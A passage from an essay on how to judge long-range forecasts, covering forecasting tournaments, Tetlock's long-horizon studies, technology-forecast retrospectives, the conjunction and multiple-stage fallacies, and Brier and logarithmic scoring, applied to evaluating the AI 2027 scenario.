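The correlations are weaker evidence against carry-over than they look. Thirty-eight questions leave a lot of room for luck, and luck in the accuracy scores shrinks any correlation with them. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in the participants' scores, and the real correlation between skill and belief about some risk is 0.3. The expected correlation between scores and beliefs is then only half as large:

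0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a study this small would miss a real correlation of that size about half the time.

The participants were also so similar in skill that a pattern would be hard to detect. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, a tenth of the gap between the typical participant and the public. Skill could matter a great deal across the whole population even if its effect is hard to see among people who are all highly skilled. The scores also combine questions about hydrogen, bioweapons and AI, so someone who understood AI well but knew little about energy could still get a middling score.

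Even a perfect measure of skill might not correlate with belief. Suppose the correct estimate of some risk is 10%. The accurate half of the participants all say 10%, while the other half split evenly between 1% and 19%. Both halves average 10%, so the correlation between accuracy and belief is zero, even though the accurate half is right.

Nobody can yet measure long-run accuracy, so the comparison is between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay about a forecasting tournament, argues that such long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions. That seems too dismissive, since people can still score an opinion stated as a probability once the forecast date arrives.

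The next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can test whether the people who did well by 2025 also did well five years later. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Until then, the tournament doesn't support treating Kokotajlo's good short-run forecasts as a reason to adopt his view of AI risk, but it isn't a strong reason against doing so either. His 2021 story was closer in subject to the later steps of *AI 2027* than a question about hydrogen is to human extinction.

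### Forecasters followed for up to 25 years

One study has tracked the same people's forecasts over both short and long horizons. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists for forecasts about world politics, some of which ran to 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

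Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table gives their Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster stated and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

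| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secessions, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secessions, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders and secessions, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

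The last column shows the score of a rule that gives every question the same probability, equal to how often such events happened. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating the rule is fairly impressive.

Errors grew with time, but the questions also became harder, because more countries had changed by the later dates. Comparing the forecasters' errors with the rule's adjusts for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was lower than the rule's by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, both groups' errors were lower than the rule's by about a third at five and ten years, but by only about an eighth at 25.

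Even at the longest horizon, 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The other participants gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over non-specialists at any horizon.

The best evidence that early accuracy can carry over comes from Tetlock and colleagues. They found that accuracy faded more slowly for forecasts about nuclear weapons, where specialists were already ahead at short range, than for forecasts about border changes. They suggested that the science behind nuclear weapons is better understood than the causes of border changes. If so, early success is a better guide to later accuracy when it comes from understanding a stable cause, and specialist knowledge alone is not enough.

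But the study is small. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, the participants spent about a minute on each candidate, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They expect accuracy to decline faster when the rate of change is unstable, as it would be in a takeoff.

In 1997 they also asked about nuclear war:

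| Chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists look better so far because there has been no nuclear war. But the two groups' estimates for 50 and 100 years are almost the same, so the specialists' better record can't help anyone choose between them. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the specialists' lead, giving them an average Brier score of 0.85 for the first two horizons, worse than the other participants' 0.73.

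An AI takeover raises the same difficulty. Each year without one improves the record of people who thought it unlikely, even if their reasons were poor. A forecaster can get an excellent score on a rare catastrophe just by predicting that it won't happen.

Evidence over shorter periods is a little more encouraging. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and those for mostly three to five years ahead captured about 13%. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes this decline as modest, although people often cite the research for the claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance within five years. In a later tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance a year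 ahead.

### Computing has been easier to predict

Much older forecasts can show which subjects people have predicted successfully decades ahead. In 1967 Herman Kahn, whose institute introduced Shell to scenarios, published *The Year 2000* with his colleague Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list. The grades ran from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Okay" and "Not Yet", to "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the innovations averaged "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as correctly predicted. The highest-graded included business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest-graded included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

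The success rate was about 80% for computers and communication, and below 50% for every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing that were already visible in 1967. Capabilities were growing and costs were falling, and both trends continued for decades.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they probably expected about that share to come true. If so, they were overconfident even about computers, the subject they forecast most accurately.

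Military forecasts show a similar difference in accuracy between fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored how far each had come true, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about technologies for gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protective equipment averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

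Much of *AI 2027* concerns computing, which gives it an advantage over most long-range technology forecasts. The advantage is smaller for its later steps, which also depend on physical construction and, as Nardo stressed, on politics.

The 2022 tournament is a reason not to rely on this pattern, even for AI. Superforecasters and experts did badly on several AI questions only three years ahead because they expected too little progress. Kott and Perconti could not have detected that kind of error, because they checked whether predicted technologies arrived and did not count those that arrived unpredicted. They described this as a profound limitation of their study and of the field.

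### Right about the event, wrong about the date

A forecaster can correctly predict an event but get its date wrong. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked both the event and its timing for about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years.

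About 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did. These figures understate the drop, because long-range forecasts could miss by more years and still count as successes. The grades for Kokotajlo's 2021 story also declined from one year to the next.

*AI 2027* would do poorly under this rule. An event that takes at most 30% longer than predicted has a pace of at least 77% (1 ÷ 1.3) of the predicted one. The scenario's overall pace for 2025 was 65%, which is below that threshold, and the later estimate of 75% is just below it. The superhuman coder, which was predicted for 23 months after publication, would count as a success if it arrived by about October 2027.

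Fye and colleagues found that forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) describes a related study for the US Defense Department, in which quantitative trends also predicted timing better than opinion did.

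These findings give some support to the AI Futures Project's method of keeping the events in its scenario and changing their dates, provided each event still has a deadline. Human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener predicted, may still happen, but few people would praise them for a prediction that came true so late.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early. This may not contradict the argument that careful scenarios tend to predict events too early, because a grader can measure the error in a date only after the event has happened. The comparison therefore leaves out events that are badly delayed or never happen, so the remaining forecasts will look less premature than the full set.

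A larger study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. All were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. The team could check 435 of them and analysed 423, using the same 30% rule. Forecasts for ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years were about equally successful. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate.

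The two studies are compatible. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, and Mullins's study included almost no forecasts of ten years or less. An equal success rate also doesn't mean equal precision, since a 20-year forecast could be off by six years and still count as a success.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned Mullins's study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd grades. For example, one forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

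The definition of success probably explains much of the variation between studies:

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations for 2000, made in 1967 | Experts' average grade was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
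| Military technology for 2020, made in the 1990s | A tested system existed by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

Kott and Perconti noted that their 76% was far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues had found. But they counted a forecast as entirely correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct, but it would fail the 30% rule, because the weapon came 15 years early and the rule allows an error of only seven and a half.

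### Which forecasts people grade, and how

A success rate also depends on how the forecasts were chosen. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014, and in 2014 journalists celebrated how much he had got right. Forecasts that turned out wrong would have attracted less attention, so a collection of famous forecasts makes foresight look more common than it is.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tried to reduce this problem by having the consultancy Arb Research assess predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and were not famous merely for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded from their nonfiction that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A grader later applied Arb's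 rubric to Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The three writers are a fairer comparison for Kokotajlo than a list of famous successful predictions, though a reputation for foresight may have helped keep their predictions in print.

Kott and Perconti's study shows how much a researcher's choices can matter. One of their sources was a war novel that they thought had predicted some technologies with "uncanny accuracy". They left out predictions that were too vague to assess and removed conditions from others, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Their list also contained contradictory forecasts. One source predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another that no laser weapons would be available on aircraft. When a list includes both sides of a disagreement, some of its forecasts will almost certainly be right.

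The graders were not fully independent either. Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army's research laboratory, and all ten assessors were civilian army employees. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. People who develop military technology may be quicker than others to accept that a prototype works, though this doesn't mean the grades were too generous.

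Vague wording leaves more room for such judgements. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would be. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to check. Albright's judges disagreed most about vague items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

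Even a clear success rate means little without something to compare it with. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study in which forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone who tossed a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time. That suggests some skill, but someone who expected current trends to continue might have done just as well. The study didn't include that kind of comparison, and Open Philanthropy found that most long-range forecasting exercises don't either.

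## How narrative detail distorts judgements of probability

Readers judge a scenario's later steps partly by whether its early ones came true and partly by how convincing the story feels. Psychologists have found that a detailed story with clear causes can feel more probable than it is. People who know about this error sometimes overcorrect by splitting a future into so many steps that it looks impossible.

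### Linda and the diplomats

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

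Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had judged how well each statement fitted the description. Feminism fits Linda and working in a bank does not, so adding feminism improves the fit. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the mistake. Training in statistics helped in some versions of the task but not in others. When people had to rank eight statements about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the mistake, about the same share as untrained undergraduates. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated only the two critical statements, 36% made it.

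The experiment most similar to judging an AI scenario used professional forecasters. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

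| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The average probability the forecasters gave to both an invasion and a diplomatic break was more than three times the average they gave to a diplomatic break of any kind.

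Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the risk, or the others may have underestimated it because they overlooked the most plausible cause of a suspension. In the second case, the detail was useful information, but a consistent forecaster would then also raise the probability of a suspension from any cause.

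A reader of *AI 2027* can apply the same check by estimating the probability that AI escapes human control by any route, and then the probability that it does so by the route in the story, which has to be lower.

### Why a cause makes a story feel more likely

The detail about feminism made the statement fit Linda better, whereas the invasion of Poland gave a reason for the diplomatic break. To test the effect of such a link, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The combination was wrongly chosen by 58%. For another group, they made the man over 55 a different, unrelated person, so his age could not help explain the heart attack. The share of errors fell to 29%, although each fact was as probable as before.

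Adding a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Half of those who saw "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it above his being a drug addict. Only 23% did so when the statement gave no motive, although it then covered killing an employee for any reason.

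Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. Suppose a Soviet invasion of Poland had a 1% chance of happening, and an invasion would have a 30% chance of leading to a break in diplomatic relations. The probability of both is 0.3%, but someone imagining the invasion has the 30% in mind, which raises their estimate.

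The researchers found some evidence that people don't simply give the 30%. In a version of the heart attack question that asked for percentages, the students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked only about men over 55, estimated that 59% had had one. The first group's estimates were too low for them to have simply answered the second group's question.

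*AI 2027* has many causal links of this kind. The theft of Agent-2 gives OpenBrain a reason to hurry, and competition with China gives the committee a reason to keep using Agent-4. Each cause makes the next event easier to accept, but it also has to happen for the scenario to come true. Tversky and Kahneman warned that relying mainly on scenarios to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading" for this reason. They still thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible.

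### Whether people misunderstand the question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been a leading critic of this research. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many people give a sensible answer to a different question, because "probable" can mean plausible or credible in everyday language. The mathematical answer doesn't depend on Linda's description, but people normally assume that what they are told is relevant, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description matter.

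Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the Linda problem to someone who wasn't a native speaker. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. In other studies, the researchers asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Between 0% and 13% of people made the error, compared with 82% to 88% in the usual version. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 67% still made the error. The word "probability" therefore seemed to matter more than whether people were thinking about a group.

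Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking about numbers of people reduces the error. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), later research showed that such questions typically cut the error rate from over 80% to between 20% and 40%.

In 2001 Kahneman and Hertwig tested their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, and predicted that the effect would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". The results were mixed, so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people online in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They also used the original study's second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. Each participant estimated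 how many of 100 similar people fitted one description.

| Character | Unlikely group alone | Both groups, joined by "and" | Both groups, joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda (bank tellers; feminists) | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| James (Republicans; artists) | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

The average estimate for Linda nearly doubled when the question also described her as a feminist, and the clearer wording made no difference. There was no such effect for James. People can therefore make this error even when they are asked clear questions about numbers, but whether they do depends on the details of the story.

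Several other changes reduce the conjunction effect. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports that the share of people choosing the combination fell from 64% to 39% when the wording discouraged them from treating the answer options as information about Linda. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, small payments reduced the error rate, and discussion reduced it much further, especially in groups of three. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that thinking aloud helped adults judge descriptions of people, but not games of chance.

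Gigerenzer's objection is a good reason not to assume that every reader who calls *AI 2027* plausible is mistaken. They may mean only that each event follows sensibly from the last. They are mistaken if they then use that impression as a probability when deciding what to do. Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation for the Istanbul results, because the participants were mostly professional forecasters choosing from a scale of percentages.

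The research also suggests judging a scenario by counting imagined futures. A reader could imagine 100 futures in which AI automates coding by 2028, then estimate in how many AI escapes human control and in how many it escapes after a divided committee votes to keep using it. This makes it easier to see that the more detailed outcome can't be the more common one.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

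Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causes people had invented for it. Carroll argued that making the event easier to imagine might be enough.

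In a 1982 study, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. But when people struggle to picture an event, they can end up thinking it less likely. That fits Kokotajlo's experience that writing out every step sometimes makes a possibility less plausible to him. But readers of his finished scenario avoid most of that struggle, because the pictures and explanations are already there.

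Considering several scenarios can also distort judgements of probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through possible futures for Canada and Japan. When they divided broad possibilities into more specific ones and thought about how each could happen, they gave the specific outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could occur. The open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than those committed to one big idea.

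Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers three separate ways it could break up, finds each fairly convincing, and assigns them probabilities of 15%, 12% and 10%. These add up to 37%, so unless the expert lowers the 80%, the total is now 117%.

Someone could make the same mistake by reading *AI 2027*, then a story in which AI progress stalls, then one in which AI remains an ordinary tool, and finding each outcome more likely after reading about it, until the probabilities total more than 100%. The solution is to write down a probability for every alternative, including "something else", and make them add up to 100%. Tetlock's later forecasting tournament included training in how to avoid totals above 100% and in considering more possible futures.

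### After the early steps come true

None of these experiments tested whether people overrate a scenario's later step after seeing its early ones come true. Their results don't apply directly to that case, because one source of error disappears when an early step happens. A forecaster estimating the probability of both a Soviet invasion and a diplomatic break could wrongly give the probability of a break given an invasion, but once the invasion had happened, that would be the right estimate for the break.

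People may still overestimate how strongly one event leads to the next when the story offers a convincing cause, as Tversky and Kahneman found in earlier work. The steps that haven't happened yet also remain a combination of events, so a long and vivid ending can seem more likely than a simple one.

Researchers could test the effect of narrative directly by giving two groups the same arguments and forecasts about AI, written as a story for one group and as a plain list for the other. After some of the early predictions had come true, they would ask both groups how likely the later ones were. If the story group gave higher probabilities, the difference would come from the storytelling, because both groups would have seen the same evidence.

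### Why the most likely path comes out too early

A scenario can mislead even if its author estimates every step correctly. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that adding up each step's most likely duration usually underestimates the total time.

Suppose a story has five independent steps, each of which takes 6 months with probability 0.6 and 18 months otherwise. An author who always chooses the most likely duration will write a story that lasts 30 months. The average is much longer:

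5 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 18) = 54 months

| Number of slow steps | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 7.8% |
| 1 | 42 months | 25.9% |
| 2 | 54 months | 34.6% |
| 3 | 66 months | 23.0% |
| 4 or 5 | 78 or 90 months | 8.7% |

All five steps run to schedule only about 8% of the time. Each step's most likely duration is 6 months, which adds up to 30 months, but the most likely total is 54. Dividing 30 by 54 gives a pace of about 56%, so events will usually seem to lag behind a story written this way when people grade it. *AI 2027*'s pace of 65% for 2025 therefore needn't mean that it misjudged any particular step.

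If the first two steps take 6 months each, the chance that the whole story finishes on time rises from 8% to only 22%. The remaining three steps take 32 months on average, compared with 18 in the story.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as how hard AI research turns out to be, makes all five steps fast or all five slow. The average is still 54 months, but the story now has a 60% chance of running to schedule, and if one step happens on time, the rest will too. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect something between these extremes, since they think takeoff would be slower if the superhuman coder arrived late.

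Always choosing the most likely event causes a similar problem, the lack of surprises that Lifland described to AXRP. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the problem to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is entirely black, but almost every image produced this way is about half white.

Which outcome is most likely also depends on how an author divides up the possibilities, as an *AI 2027* co-author pointed out in reply. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of having the goals its makers intended and a 5% chance of having each of 12 other goals. The intended goals are the most likely single outcome, but the AI has a 60% chance of being misaligned. The *AI 2027* team first decided whether the AI would be misaligned, then chose a specific goal for it.

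The team treated research breakthroughs in much the same way. It expected some before the superhuman coder, so it put two specific ones into the story shortly before that point. If other breakthroughs happen instead, that should count only slightly against the scenario.

### Multiplying until anything looks impossible

Someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may list everything that has to happen, give each item a modest probability and multiply them together. Yudkowsky warned in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this method can make almost any event look impossible. Marcus's eight conditions with a 5% chance each are an extreme example.

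Yudkowsky's own example was a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the last two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win.

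Among these cases, Silver's forecast comes closest to the situation of someone judging a scenario partway through. His mistake was to leave the later probabilities unchanged when he imagined the earlier stages going well. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.4. Judged in advance, his chance at any one stage was 50%, as in Silver's forecast:

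0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But his chance of passing all six was about 11%, rather than 2%:

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

After he passed four stages, the probability that he was a strong candidate would have risen from 20% to about 87%, and his chance of passing the last two would have been 72%. The early stages helped so much in predicting the later ones because his popularity with Republican voters affected them all. In *AI 2027*, the steps from better coding to automated research may be linked in this way, but the committee's vote has much less in common with the 2025 benchmark scores.

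Yudkowsky thought people find it hard to imagine being surprised. They may accept in principle that the probability of a later step should assume the earlier steps succeeded, but they adjust it much less than they would if they saw those steps succeed. He also thought people overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer moderate probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%, compared with 11% if each has an 80% chance.

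*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. Yudkowsky went further and recommended never estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its stages. That seems too strong, since this multiplication is the chain rule of probability. In the comments on his post, someone who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. A critic of such an estimate still has to show which probability is wrong or which route to the outcome is missing.

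### The estimate for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimated the probability that companies would have deployed it at scale by 2043. To do this, they assigned a probability to each of ten conditions, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

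| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
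| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that they had used conditional probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also thought it would face more risk of war and regulation, because rival countries and workers would feel threatened.

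Some readers on a forum for effective altruists still found the conditional probabilities too low. One argued that if the algorithms existed, companies could use them to improve software and chips, even if they were expensive to run at first, so costs should fall quickly. Another replied that this was a disagreement about the numbers, not a fallacy, and that one author had known about the multiple-stage fallacy when writing the paper.

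The second reader seems right, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a specific argument for the 16%. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years. Someone who thinks AI will need far less computing power than a brain does can reject their number without rejecting the method.

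But correcting one or two numbers doesn't change the conclusion much. Raising the second condition from 40% to 80% and the third from 16% to 50% brings the combined probability to only 2.5%. To reach 50%, the ten conditions would need to average about 93%. A reader who thinks transformative AI is likely by 2043 therefore has to be confident about nearly every condition, or think some of them aren't necessary.

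Some of them aren't necessary for the later steps of *AI 2027*. Superintelligence could exist before robots were cheap or before AI could do most jobs for $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that cost is irrelevant if an AI has to design only one weapon capable of destroying humanity. Their 0.4% is an estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all the work in the economy, and the chance of an AI takeover could be much higher.

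## How to score a narrative against probabilistic forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote down probabilities in their forecast about 2043, so if they turn out to be badly wrong, anyone will be able to measure how wrong. With a story, a grader can usually only mark each statement as true or false, and the obvious way to score it is to count how many came true.

### What a hit count leaves out

The LessWrong grader marked 19 of the 35 claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 story as fully correct. That count gives "The hype is building" the same weight as a precise figure for the largest training run of 2024. The grader's difficulty scores help, but they depend on hindsight. Other people's forecasts of the same events, made in 2021, would have shown directly how hard each claim was.

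Claims also overlap. When a company's revenue triples, its valuation usually rises too, so an author who predicts both may get two hits for one insight.

The count also ignores how confident the author was. Two authors may both write that China will pool its AI research, one because they think it 90% likely and the other because they think it 40% likely but more likely than any alternative. If it doesn't happen, each has one miss, although the first author made a much bigger mistake.

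### Scores for probabilities

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, takes confidence into account. Suppose an author gives each of five claims a 70% chance, and three come true. Each hit adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each miss adds 0.7² = 0.49:

(3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) ÷ 5 = 0.25

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. If a reader treats the five claims as certain, each of the two misses adds 1 and the hits add 0, so the score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40.

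The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

| How the five claims are read | Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% each | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| 50% each | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Certain | 0.40 | Infinite |

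A forecaster who calls events certain and is wrong even once gets an infinite score as a penalty. Nobody should read a scenario's predictions as certain, but a grader can't calculate a fairer score without probabilities.

Five claims are also too few to judge an author by. An author whose 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that 70% come true in the long run, still has about a 47% chance of getting three or fewer out of five right.

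The Brier score squares the gap between probability and outcome, which gives authors a reason to report the probabilities they believe. Suppose an author thinks a claim is 70% likely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the author expects 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. If a grader used the unsquared gap, the author would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so the grader would reward authors for turning their forecasts into flat statements. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

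Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores from different sets of events, because some events are easier to predict than others. Weather forecasters therefore often compare a forecast with a simple reference forecast for the same events. For the Brier score, the calculation is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the reference. If extending existing trends would have scored 0.15 on the five claims above, the author's 0.25 gives a skill of about −0.67, so readers would have done better to extend the trends. Forecasters can sometimes improve their expected skill by misstating their beliefs, although this advantage is negligible over many independent forecasts. A scenario contains few independent claims, so a grader should also publish the raw scores.

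### Scoring a story one step at a time

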